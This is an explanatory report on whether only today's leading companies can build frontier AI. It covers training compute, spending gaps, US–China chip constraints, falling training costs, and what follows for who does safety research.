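# Can only today's leading companies build frontier AI? How fast capability spreads, and who should do safety research

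## What frontier AI is and what it takes to build it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most are large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text, code and images. People use them to write software, do research and carry out long jobs on a computer. A handful of companies build frontier models, at great expense. People who work on AI policy disagree about whether the number of companies has to stay that small, and many of their proposals depend on the answer.

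A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability reached so far. That standard keeps rising, so a model can drop out of the class within months without changing. The leader is whoever reaches a given level of capability first, and a follower reaches it later. For example, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of a model in November 2026 that matched one Anthropic had offered since early September, according to the measure used in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Anthropic was therefore the leader at that level, and Moonshot was a follower.

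Models also differ in who can access them. Training produces a very long list of numbers, called the model's parameters or weights, and anyone with the weights and enough hardware can run the model. Outsiders can use a closed model only through a service run by the developer or its partners. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. An internal model is one that a company uses but has not released. Public rankings mostly omit internal models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached their published scores earlier in private.

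An open-weight model is not necessarily open source. Mozilla checked sixteen notable open releases for *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) and found that none included the recipe for the training data, which the Open Source Initiative's definition of open source requires. In *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List*, Lambert (2026) recommends treating openness as a matter of degree that depends on the licence, the cost of running the model and access to the data.

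### Who is at the frontier in December 2026

The leading companies are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In mid-November, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on an index that combines nine evaluations (*OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The order depends on the test. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, biology and finance.

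The strongest open-weight developers are mostly Chinese. On 3 December, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the top open-weight model on the long-run scale that Raschka uses, scoring 337, while Fable 5.2 scored 368. DeepSeek and Z.ai, also Chinese, had the best open-weight models in late October, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), shortly before Moonshot released its own. The best American open-weight model is Amazon's Ergo, which came out on 1 December and scored 323 on the same scale. All of these developers are some months behind the leaders.

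### How developers build a frontier model

Developers train frontier models on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many multiplications at once. They need hundreds or thousands of these chips, wired together to work as one machine. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024). Chips of that class draw up to about 700 watts each, so the cluster needed up to about 1.4 megawatts, not counting cooling.

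The number of chips a developer has, multiplied by the time it can wait, limits the model it can build. The Korean company Upstage had 480 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips and three months. The *Solar Open Technical Report* (2026) describes how its engineers chose a model size of roughly 100 billion parameters to fit that budget. The developers of A.X K2, part of a South Korean government project for a national AI model, also started from a fixed budget of 512 B200s for about 70 days, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026).

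Building a frontier model also takes data, which developers count in tokens (words or pieces of words). V3 was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and its larger successor, V4-Pro, on 33 trillion, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Open-weight developers now use far more data for a model of a given size than they used to. Tokens per active parameter have grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page. Training a small model on this much data costs more but saves money every time someone uses the model. Data quality also matters. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a base model that matched V4-Pro's in the company's own tests while using far fewer parameters for each token, and it attributes this partly to better data selection.

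Engineers try out designs on small models before they commit the whole cluster. Upstage compared a prototype with 1 billion active parameters against a conventional 3-billion-parameter model, on 50 to 100 billion tokens, to find out which choices kept training stable. DeepSeek also ran such trials, but its cost figure of $5.576 million for V3 covers only the official training run, at an assumed rent of $2 per GPU-hour. It excludes the earlier research and the tests of architectures, algorithms and data. A newcomer could train a model like V3 for that price only if it already knew what DeepSeek learned from its trials, though DeepSeek's published reports now include some of that knowledge.

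The main run is called pretraining. The model repeatedly predicts the next token in the text, and each error leads to a small adjustment of its parameters. For V3 this took 2.664 million GPU-hours over a little less than two months. In long runs, the error sometimes jumps beyond recovery, and the engineers have to return to an earlier saved version. DeepSeek reports that it never had to do this with V3.

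A pretrained model continues text well but is much worse at following instructions or finishing a long task. Developers therefore fine-tune it on worked examples and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever produced the high scores. For V3, all of this took 5,000 GPU-hours, less than 0.2% of the total. This stage has since become a much bigger part of the work. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to match them all.

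Moonshot built Kimi K3.1 Pro from its existing Kimi K3 by putting far more computing power into reinforcement learning, the last stage of training, across hundreds of domains. The score on the company's own test of long coding tasks rose from about 56% to 61%, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*. So a developer with a good base model can improve it without repeating pretraining, but needs a large stock of tasks with checkable answers and isolated computers on which the model can attempt them.

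Building frontier AI takes specialised staff. DeepSeek's engineers wrote their own code for moving data between machines. They also trained V3 largely in 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise but needs less computing power, and which they said nobody had shown to work at such a scale. They had already tried V3's two main design ideas on the previous model, V2. Such experience builds up from one training run to the next, and a new company with the same chips would start without it.

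### Training compute

The standard measure of a training run is its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training the model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation. A simple rule gives a good estimate for pretraining:

FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations training takes per active parameter for each token. Processing the token takes two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many, which adds four.

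The word "active" matters because most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design: they contain many sub-networks and send each token through only a few of them. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for any one token. With its 14.8 trillion training tokens, that gives:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Using all 671 billion parameters would make the estimate eighteen times too high. The estimate from active parameters also fits the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reports, since it implies that each chip did about 340 trillion operations a second, well within what an H800 can do. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as for V3. For Upstage's small trials, it gives no more than 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP each, around one eight-hundredth of the company's planned main run.

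The rule leaves out the extra work of relating distant parts of a long text to each other. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, where the model also uses operations to produce its attempts. As that stage grows, the rule accounts for less of the total.

Developers of closed models rarely publish the inputs, so outsiders have to estimate them. The figures below are from the research group Epoch AI. The last column is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of capability that Epoch fits statistically to many benchmarks.

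| Model | Release | Access | Training compute (FLOP) | Confidence in the estimate | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Closed | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Likely | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | Speculative | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Speculative | 150 |
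| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | Open-weight | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | January 2026 | Open-weight | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Likely | 148 |

Compute alone does not determine capability. Kimi K2.5, released five months after GPT-5, came within two points of it using less than a tenth of the estimated compute. Grok 4 probably used the most compute of any model here but scored below both. Part of the explanation is algorithmic efficiency, the amount of capability gained from a given amount of training compute, which rises as methods improve. Another part may be distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one.

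### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that "others can build frontier AI too" may mean that other developers can reach some level of capability before anyone else, that they can match the leaders later, or only that others can download the capability without building anything. These claims need different evidence, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much they differ.

Moonshot clearly caught up with a level that Anthropic had reached earlier, but it is much less clear whether it can take the lead. In October, Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3.1 Pro first on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, with 67%. In Moonshot AI's own run, Kimi scored 65.7%, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. A margin of about a point on one test, where the leader depends on who ran it, is weak evidence that Moonshot can lead in general. On the full index, Kimi was 12 points behind.

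Anyone has been able to download Kimi K3.1 Pro since early November, when Moonshot put the weights on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, as reported in TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Running it is harder. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 in compressed form, which a home computer with a consumer graphics card cannot realistically handle, as 问舟 (2026) points out in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. In July, even Moonshot had to stop taking new subscribers three days after unveiling Kimi K3, because demand had outgrown its computing capacity, according to Krywko (2026) in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models*. Still, a company or university that can rent a few servers gets the capability for a tiny fraction of what it cost to create. It can adapt the released model, but it has to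 wait until a developer decides to release the next one.

Even if only a few rich companies can build frontier AI, they need not be the present ones. In September 2026, MiMo-V2.6-Pro from Xiaomi, which makes phones and electric cars, became the top open-weight model on the Artificial Analysis index, two points above xAI's closed Grok 4.6 (Franzen, 2026, *'Better than DeepSeek'*). Amazon, also outside the leading three, tested Ergo on private software tasks from its own business (Amazon, 2026). Ergo solved 65%, compared with 55% for OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 and more than 80% for the current GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

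Both cases suggest that newcomers can join the group near the front, at least as followers. But Xiaomi and Amazon are very wealthy, so their entry isn't evidence against the view that entry takes great wealth. Refuting that view would require a developer that got just as far with little money. DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure doesn't show that it was such a developer, because the figure leaves out other costs.

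### Safety research

Safety research aims to understand, measure and reduce the risk of serious harm from AI systems, whether the harm comes from behaviour the developers did not intend or from misuse. It includes testing models for dangerous abilities, studying their internal workings, and developing ways to train them to behave as intended and to monitor them in use.

Who should do safety research depends partly on who can build frontier models. If only today's leading companies can, researchers who need the newest models must get those companies' permission, and a safety method protects people once a few companies adopt it. If other developers catch up within months, they all have to adopt the method too, including some that have never employed a safety team. Where capable models are free to download, outside researchers can study their inner workings without permission, but other people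 can also remove their safeguards.

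## The case that only a few companies can stay at the frontier

Whether outside safety researchers will always need a few companies' permission depends first on whether those companies can stay ahead of everyone else. The main argument that they can is that they have many times more computing power than most of their rivals, which helps them discover better methods as well as train bigger models.

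### Spending on compute

Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Epoch AI's breakdown of the three companies' spending, in millions of dollars, covers differing periods.

| Company | Period | Revenue | Compute for research and training | Compute for serving users | All expenses |
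|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | 4,500 | 4,100 | 2,700 | 9,700 |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | 53 | 142 | 38 | 314 |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | 27 | 183 | 9 | 312 |

Scaled up to a full year, MiniMax and Z.ai's compute spending comes to about $620 million. Anthropic's is $6.8 billion, eleven times as much. For research and training alone, the ratio is about seven. Even that may be too high, because the Chinese companies probably spent more later in the year. The Anthropic figures come from press reports, while MiniMax and Z.ai published theirs when they listed on the stock market.

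Anthropic paid nearly $10 billion for compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, more than in all of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. OpenAI has committed to roughly $50 billion of compute for 2026, according to Epoch AI. Rivals have to increase their spending just as fast to avoid falling further behind, and few have the income to do so. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*.

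Most research compute goes to work other than the final training runs of released models. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million paid for final runs. The rest went to experiments, basic research and synthetic training data. That remaining $4.5 billion is about 800 times the cost DeepSeek gives for DeepSeek-V3's official training run. MiniMax and Z.ai also spend much more on experiments than on final runs, so companies that follow the leaders evidently can't skip this work.

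### Why less compute rarely means better ideas

A company with a tenth of the compute could still compete if it used its compute ten times as well. As a rough rule:

effective compute = training compute × algorithmic efficiency

A new method that everyone adopts makes both companies more efficient, so the tenfold gap between them remains. To close it, the poorer company needs gains that the richer one doesn't share. It can get some by copying the leader's methods or training on its outputs, but this mostly helps a follower catch up. To overtake the leader, the poorer company has to invent better methods faster than the leader does.

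A company with fewer resources might plausibly find more efficient methods than a rich one, because scarcity forces it to look for savings. DeepSeek, for example, invented a way for a model to store much less information about the text it has already processed, and a form of reinforcement learning that needs less compute. A rich company may also be more cautious, since a risky design that fails in a huge training run wastes far more money.

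Epoch AI expects rich companies to find new methods at least as fast as poorer ones. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one, so researchers have to test it at several sizes, and the larger tests are expensive. A company with ten times the compute can test ten times as many ideas at a given size, or the same number on much larger models. Some methods also give bigger gains at larger scale, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models.

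Rich companies can also hire the best researchers. Junior research scientists earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. The American salaries are about twice as high even after adjusting for the cost of living. Dan Wang writes in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (2026) that Chinese researchers move to American companies partly because they will have more compute to work with.

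The historical record fits this view. Google and OpenAI, which both had plenty of compute, developed the transformer-based language model, the scaling laws that predict how performance improves with size, and the first reasoning models. But they also employed many of the best researchers, so it is impossible to separate the effects of compute and talent from this record. Some of these ideas may not have needed much compute to discover. The record therefore supports the claim that companies with less compute have rarely been first more strongly than the claim that they can't be.

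### Fixed costs and natural monopoly

Economists have a more general reason to expect few companies at the frontier. Developing a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If development costs F and serving each unit of demand costs c, a company that serves q units has an average cost of:

F / q + c

Average cost falls as q grows, so the company with the most customers can charge the least or spend the most on its next model. If two companies split the market, each has to pay the fixed cost F. Economists call a market a natural monopoly when one company can supply all of it more cheaply than two or more could. Korinek and Vipra (2025), in *Concentrating intelligence*, warn that AI could become one because pretraining is so expensive. They also point to economies of scope, since a single general-purpose model can serve many industries.

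When Korinek and Vipra's working paper *Concentrating Intelligence* came out in 2024, the market looked highly competitive. Sixteen developers had surpassed the original GPT-4, which had led alone a little over a year earlier. Users comparing answers side by side preferred the top company's model to the fourth-ranked company's only about 58% of the time. With products so similar, companies undercut each other until prices barely covered the cost of serving users.

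Fierce price competition can lead to concentration, because prices that cover only the serving cost c leave nothing to pay for F, the fixed cost of research and training. In 2025, Anthropic's revenue exceeded its serving costs by $1.8 billion, but its research and training compute cost $4.1 billion, and investors had to cover the difference. If investors lose patience, the companies with the fewest customers will probably be the first to give up or merge.

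Still, the argument supports a small group better than a single winner. Two years after the working paper, three companies share the lead. AI chips are scarce, so a company trying to serve the whole market would have to outbid everyone else for them, which could raise c as the company grew. Governments may also pay for a domestic developer even when a foreign one is cheaper, as South Korea does.

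Mergers up and down the supply chain could also reduce the number of companies at the frontier. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, describes growing incentives for AI developers to combine with chip and data suppliers and with makers of consumer products. A newcomer might then have to buy chips from a competitor.

### The rising price of a training run

From 2016 to 2024, the cost of the most compute-intensive training runs grew about 2.4-fold a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). If that growth continued, the largest runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027, which only the best-funded organisations could afford.

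Costs have since grown a little more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch AI's data up to July 2026, reports that the most expensive training run now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. That is roughly ten times as much as GPT-4's in 2023, or about a doubling each year. The estimates are very uncertain and cover only hardware and energy, not researchers' salaries.

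The supply of chips may matter more than the price. Each year, frontier training compute grows about fivefold, while the total computing power of the AI chips sold per quarter grows only 2.5-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). If both trends continue, the number of frontier runs that a quarter's new chips could support will halve every year. That isn't a tight limit yet, because Epoch AI finds that frontier developers probably hold less than half of the world's AI compute. But eventually, either the growth in training compute will have to slow or fewer companies will be able to keep up.

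### The compute gap between the United States and China

The strongest companies behind the leaders are Chinese, and American export controls limit the chips they can buy. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) studied this gap in computing power using satellite images of a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, probably one of the largest AI data centres in China. They counted and measured the cooling units on its buildings to work out how much heat the units could remove, and from that estimated how much power the computers could use. They then used data on Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips were inside.

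The operating buildings hold about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B. Together these have about as much computing power as 81,000 Nvidia H100s, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The gap is partly due to the chips themselves. A 910C has about three-quarters of the computing power of an H100, while Nvidia's newer B200 has two and a half times that of an H100.

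Horinger will probably fall further behind. It should grow by three-quarters, to about 141,000 H100-equivalents, by early 2028, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). But Epoch AI also reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that pace, the record would roughly quadruple over the same period.

Comparing only the largest sites in America and China exaggerates the gap between the two countries. Colossus 2 has fourteen times the capacity of Horinger, but Dan Wang puts America's total capacity at roughly seven times China's. Chinese companies can also spread their work over several sites, rent computers abroad or use smuggled chips.

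Money is another constraint. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in a single year, according to Brookings. On average, each of the four would spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

China has plenty of electricity for data centres, but it can't make enough good chips. Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). The main bottleneck today is high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. China is expanding its own production of this memory, and Epoch AI expects that by 2028 the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will start to replace memory as the main constraint. Export controls make both problems harder to solve.

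The gap depends heavily on export controls, so loosening them could shrink it quickly. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that if the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would gain more AI computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. In November 2026, the US government instead tightened the controls with a rule to stop Chinese developers from renting American chips in overseas data centres.

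Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) models the gap under two policies. If Washington lets Chinese companies rent compute from the big American cloud providers, the gap peaks at seven times in 2027 and falls to between three and five times by 2030. With strict enforcement, it reaches twelve times in 2027 and could be anywhere from five to seventeen times by 2030, depending on how well China's own chip industry does. The two ranges for 2030 overlap at five times, and a forecast that Chinese developers will stay far behind rests partly on a forecast of China's chip production.

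### When AI speeds up AI research

The capability gap could grow while the compute gap stays constant if AI does more of the work of building AI. A leading company uses a new model internally before releasing it. The model writes code, runs experiments and analyses the results, so the next model is ready sooner. That model is better at research, so it speeds up work on its successor even more. A follower can do the same, but with a weaker model and fewer chips to run it on.

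A follower's weaker model and its shortage of chips have different effects. Suppose a follower is six months behind but has as many chips as the leader, and the speed of research depends only on how good a company's current model is. The follower then goes through the same stages as the leader, always six months later, but those six months cover more progress as research speeds up. If the leader's research runs at three times the old pace, six months of it bring as much progress as eighteen months used to.

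If the follower has a tenth of the leader's chips, it can run only a tenth as many AI researchers and experiments at every stage. It takes longer than the leader did to get through each stage, so the lag grows. This is the more worrying case for followers, and the one Epoch AI has in mind when it warns that leaders can run more of the best AIs.

Two things could weaken the effect. Followers can pay to use the leaders' released models in their own research, so the leaders have better models to work with only while they keep their best ones private. Research may also get harder as the easy improvements run out, which would slow the leaders first.

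In April 2026, Epoch AI judged the speed-up so far to be "maybe noticeable but not game-changing", and expected that to change within a few years. In November, it tried six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it sets for employees. That suggests public models can't yet replace a researcher. But a model can save researchers a lot of time without replacing them, and the leading companies have stronger models in-house. Rhodium Group wrote in December that AI can't yet build its successor without human help, but may be close. The argument depends on how much faster a leading company works with its internal models than without them, which none of these sources measured.

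Anthropic argues that the United States has only a short time to use its compute lead before AI can improve itself, and should tighten export controls now. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026, disagrees. He sees self-improvement as another step in ordinary AI development and thinks tighter controls would push China to make its own chips. Both have a great deal of money at stake, since controls hold back Anthropic's competitors and cost Nvidia sales.

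### Why the few could be different companies

These arguments suggest that the frontier will have room for only a few companies, but they don't show that today's leaders will keep their places. A rich enough newcomer can buy compute, and much of the world's supply belongs to companies that don't build frontier models. xAI showed that this could work when, within 17 months of its founding, it reached the top three on the ranking that Korinek and Vipra used in 2024.

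Anthropic has also risen quickly. It spent $433 million on compute in 2023, and at the end of 2025 it was almost certainly well behind OpenAI in computing power, according to Epoch AI. By November 2026, it had the top model on the Artificial Analysis index. A company can therefore overcome a moderate disadvantage in compute, though this doesn't show that it could overcome a tenfold one.

Owning the most compute doesn't guarantee the best model either. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has the world's largest AI data centre, but its Grok models trail those of the three leaders. Anthropic uses SpaceX's older site, Colossus 1, according to Epoch AI.

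Entry is still very expensive. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $38 billion to build. It also found that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to Anthropic's growth, but Anthropic can show investors its customers and a leading model. In June, Epoch AI projected that investment spending by five of the largest American technology companies would exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter of 2026. If even they are short of cash, probably only a few very large companies and some governments could enter.

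A change in how AI improves could make that list longer. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that many more companies could build frontier models if progress stopped depending on ever-larger pretraining runs. Reports at the time suggested that the biggest runs had disappointed their developers. Developers have since come to rely more on reinforcement learning, but it also takes a lot of compute, and the leaders' spending has accelerated. Caputo's scenario would need a method that works well without much compute of any kind.

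The clearest refutation of the claim that only a few rich companies can stay at the frontier would be for a developer with a tenth of the leaders' total compute budget to reach a new level of general capability before any of them. The budget would have to include failed experiments, and the lead would have to hold up across many tests and against the leaders' internal models. A cheap model that matched the leaders some months later wouldn't be enough, because the claim is compatible with other developers catching up later.

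The argument about AI-accelerated research could fail separately. If the leaders came to rely on AI for most of their research, and developers with a tenth of their compute still reached each new level as soon after them as they do now, the leaders' extra compute would not be lengthening their lead, even if it sped up progress.

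## The case that other developers can follow within months

A developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute can't train the leaders' newest model today, but it may be able to train an equally good one later, because cheaper chips and better training methods keep lowering the cost of reaching a given level of capability. How long the developer has to wait depends on how fast that cost falls and how much less it can spend than the leaders did.

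### The access effect and the performance effect

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, describe training as two conversions. Money buys computing operations, and the operations buy performance:

b = f_h(i)

p = f_a(b) = f_a(f_h(i))

Here i is the investment in dollars, b is the number of operations it buys, and p is the performance of the resulting model, such as how accurately it predicts text. The function f_h stands for hardware price-performance and f_a for algorithmic efficiency. Both improve over time, so the same investment buys more performance each year.

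Suppose a level of performance costs $1 billion today, and chips and methods together become ten times as efficient over the next two years. The same performance will then cost $100 million, so more developers will be able to afford it. Pilz and colleagues call this the access effect. They also describe a performance effect, in which a company that still spends $1 billion gets a model that would have cost $10 billion with the old chips and methods.

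People who expect capability to spread can therefore point to the developer in the model that now needs only $100 million, while those who expect a few companies to stay ahead can point out that the richest developer has advanced in the meantime. Pilz and colleagues accept both points. They expect new capabilities, including dangerous ones, to appear first at the companies that spend the most, then at smaller companies and eventually among individuals.

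The basic version of the model assumes that every developer's spending stays constant and that all developers benefit from each improvement at the same time. Both assumptions make followers look better off than they are, since the leaders have increased their spending faster and keep many of their methods secret. But the model also assumes that developers can use only the AI systems they train themselves, which makes followers look worse off, since they can also download open-weight models or pay to use closed ones.

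A performance ceiling would let followers catch up with the leaders, because near it the performance effect fades while the access effect continues. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so spending a thousand times as much on that task now gains almost nothing. The ceiling can also come from what a task requires. An app that only has to recognise a fixed list of voice commands gains nothing from a model that also understands rare words.

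Leaders could still profit from a small advantage near a ceiling. In financial trading or a lawsuit, being slightly better than the opponent can win everything. A leader may also keep its customers after losing its technical advantage, for example because it has built its model into products they already use.

General-purpose AI doesn't seem to be near a ceiling. According to Epoch AI, the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

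### What a billion-dollar training run costs three years later

The model becomes more useful with numbers in it. Pilz and colleagues cite research showing that the price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, and that the compute needed for a fixed accuracy in image recognition halved every nine months. Together, these trends reduce the cost of a fixed capability each year by a factor of:

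2^(12/24) × 2^(12/9) ≈ 1.41 × 2.52 ≈ 3.6

Over three years, the cost falls about 45-fold, and a $1 billion training run comes down to about $22 million.

Newer figures for language models give almost the same answer. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI. The newest estimate of algorithmic progress, from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), pools four earlier estimates and is about 2.5-fold a year, with a range of 1.5 to 7.5. Together, these rates cut the cost of a fixed capability 3.7-fold a year, so the $1 billion run would cost about $19 million after three years.

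However, Tadepalli mainly wanted to know how fast models get cheaper to run, not to train. His main input was the falling price of using open-weight models. After subtracting the effect of cheaper hardware, *The Price of Progress* (2025) credits algorithms with about a threefold improvement each year. The other three inputs concern training.

Estimates of how quickly training becomes more efficient vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year, based on a 2024 study. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho guesses about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each capability level with the least compute, and gets the highest figure. The table applies each estimate to the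 same $1 billion training run. Every row except the first uses Epoch AI's figure for chips.

| Estimate | Algorithmic gain per year | Cost after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and colleagues (image recognition) | 2.5× | $22 million |
| Tadepalli | 2.5× (1.5× to 7.5×) | $19 million ($0.7 million to $86 million) |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2× to 6× | $1.4 million to $38 million |
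| Epoch AI | 10× (2× to 50×) | $300,000 ($2,400 to $38 million) |
| MIRI | 60× | $1,400 |

The lowest costs aren't believable as forecasts. Researchers have to estimate the trend from a few models, often without knowing how much compute the developers used. They can also mistake differences between companies for progress over time. For example, GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. Ho points out that at that rate, efficiency would rise by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year.

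The same arithmetic shows how long a poorer developer has to wait. If its budget stays constant, the time until it can afford what the leader has now is:

years = ln(leader's budget ÷ follower's budget) ÷ ln(annual fall in cost)

A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would follow 21 months later under Tadepalli's estimate, or 10 months later under Ho's. If it also doubled its budget every year, the 21 months would fall to 14.

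Falling costs alone would therefore let others follow within months only if algorithms were improving very fast. Yet the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months in early 2026, according to Epoch AI. Either efficiency is rising faster than Tadepalli estimates, or followers have other advantages, such as being able to copy the leaders.

### GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3.2

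Two well-known models provide a check on these estimates. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 126 on the ECI. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, scores 146 and took a fifth as much compute to train. The scores are uncertain by several points, but their ranges (about 122 to 134 and 143 to 152) don't overlap.

If V3.2 had only matched GPT-4, the fivefold saving would imply that efficiency rose 1.8-fold a year. V3.2 scored 20 points higher, so efficiency probably rose faster than that. At Tadepalli's rate, matching GPT-4 in December 2025 would have taken about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek used about two and a half times that much, which left plenty of compute for surpassing GPT-4.

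The comparison may make DeepSeek look more efficient than it was. Counts of training compute usually leave out the compute used for any larger model whose outputs helped train the smaller one. V3.2 also works through problems at length before answering, so some of its advantage comes from using more compute for each question.

In another case, the follower matched the earlier model but did not surpass it. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Three months later, DeepSeek released an updated version of R1 that has the same ECI score, 142, and was trained with about an eighth as much compute.

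The performance effect is visible in the same data. Ten days after DeepSeek released V3.2, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, which scores 154. DeepSeek was still behind the 2025 leader, although it had far surpassed the leader of 2023.

### Efficiency gains that depend on scale

The cost example assumes that a better method helps a small developer as much as a large one. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) disputes this. An earlier study had estimated that training language models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023, and the paper tries to identify the inventions responsible.

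They first removed modern improvements from a small transformer and measured how much more compute it then needed to predict text equally well. Together, the changes they tested, including the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, made training only 7.9 times as efficient. Even after they added other researchers' estimates for better data and other improvements, the total gain was less than 100-fold.

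Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The trend implies a factor of about 350 at the compute budgets of 2023. Developers also learned to balance model size against the amount of data, which matters more in large runs. Together, this balancing and the switch to transformers account for 88% of the efficiency gains that the researchers could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. They estimate that a decade of better algorithms may have brought only a twentyfold gain in very small training runs, less than the gain from better chips.

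If they are right, developers with little compute get less out of each new method. The usual estimates may also exaggerate how fast the compute needed for a fixed capability falls. When a leader trains a larger transformer, its efficiency relative to an old LSTM goes up, even if nobody has invented anything. But this doesn't reduce the compute that a follower already using transformers needs to match last year's capability.

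Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates the size of this effect from an earlier version of the paper's figures. Efficiency doubled about every 7 months when compute grew as it did historically, but only every 13 months when compute stayed fixed at a low level. At the slower rate, the cost of the $1 billion run would still fall to about $44 million after three years, so the access effect would be weaker but still substantial. Future efficiency gains could be even slower, because nearly all of the gain at fixed compute came from the switch to transformers.

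The finding matters more for universities and small start-ups than for the companies now close behind the leaders. DeepSeek trained V3.2 with about 300 times the compute that Gundlach and colleagues used for their 2023 estimate. At that scale, DeepSeek should get most of the benefit of methods that work best in large runs, though less than a company with ten times as much compute.

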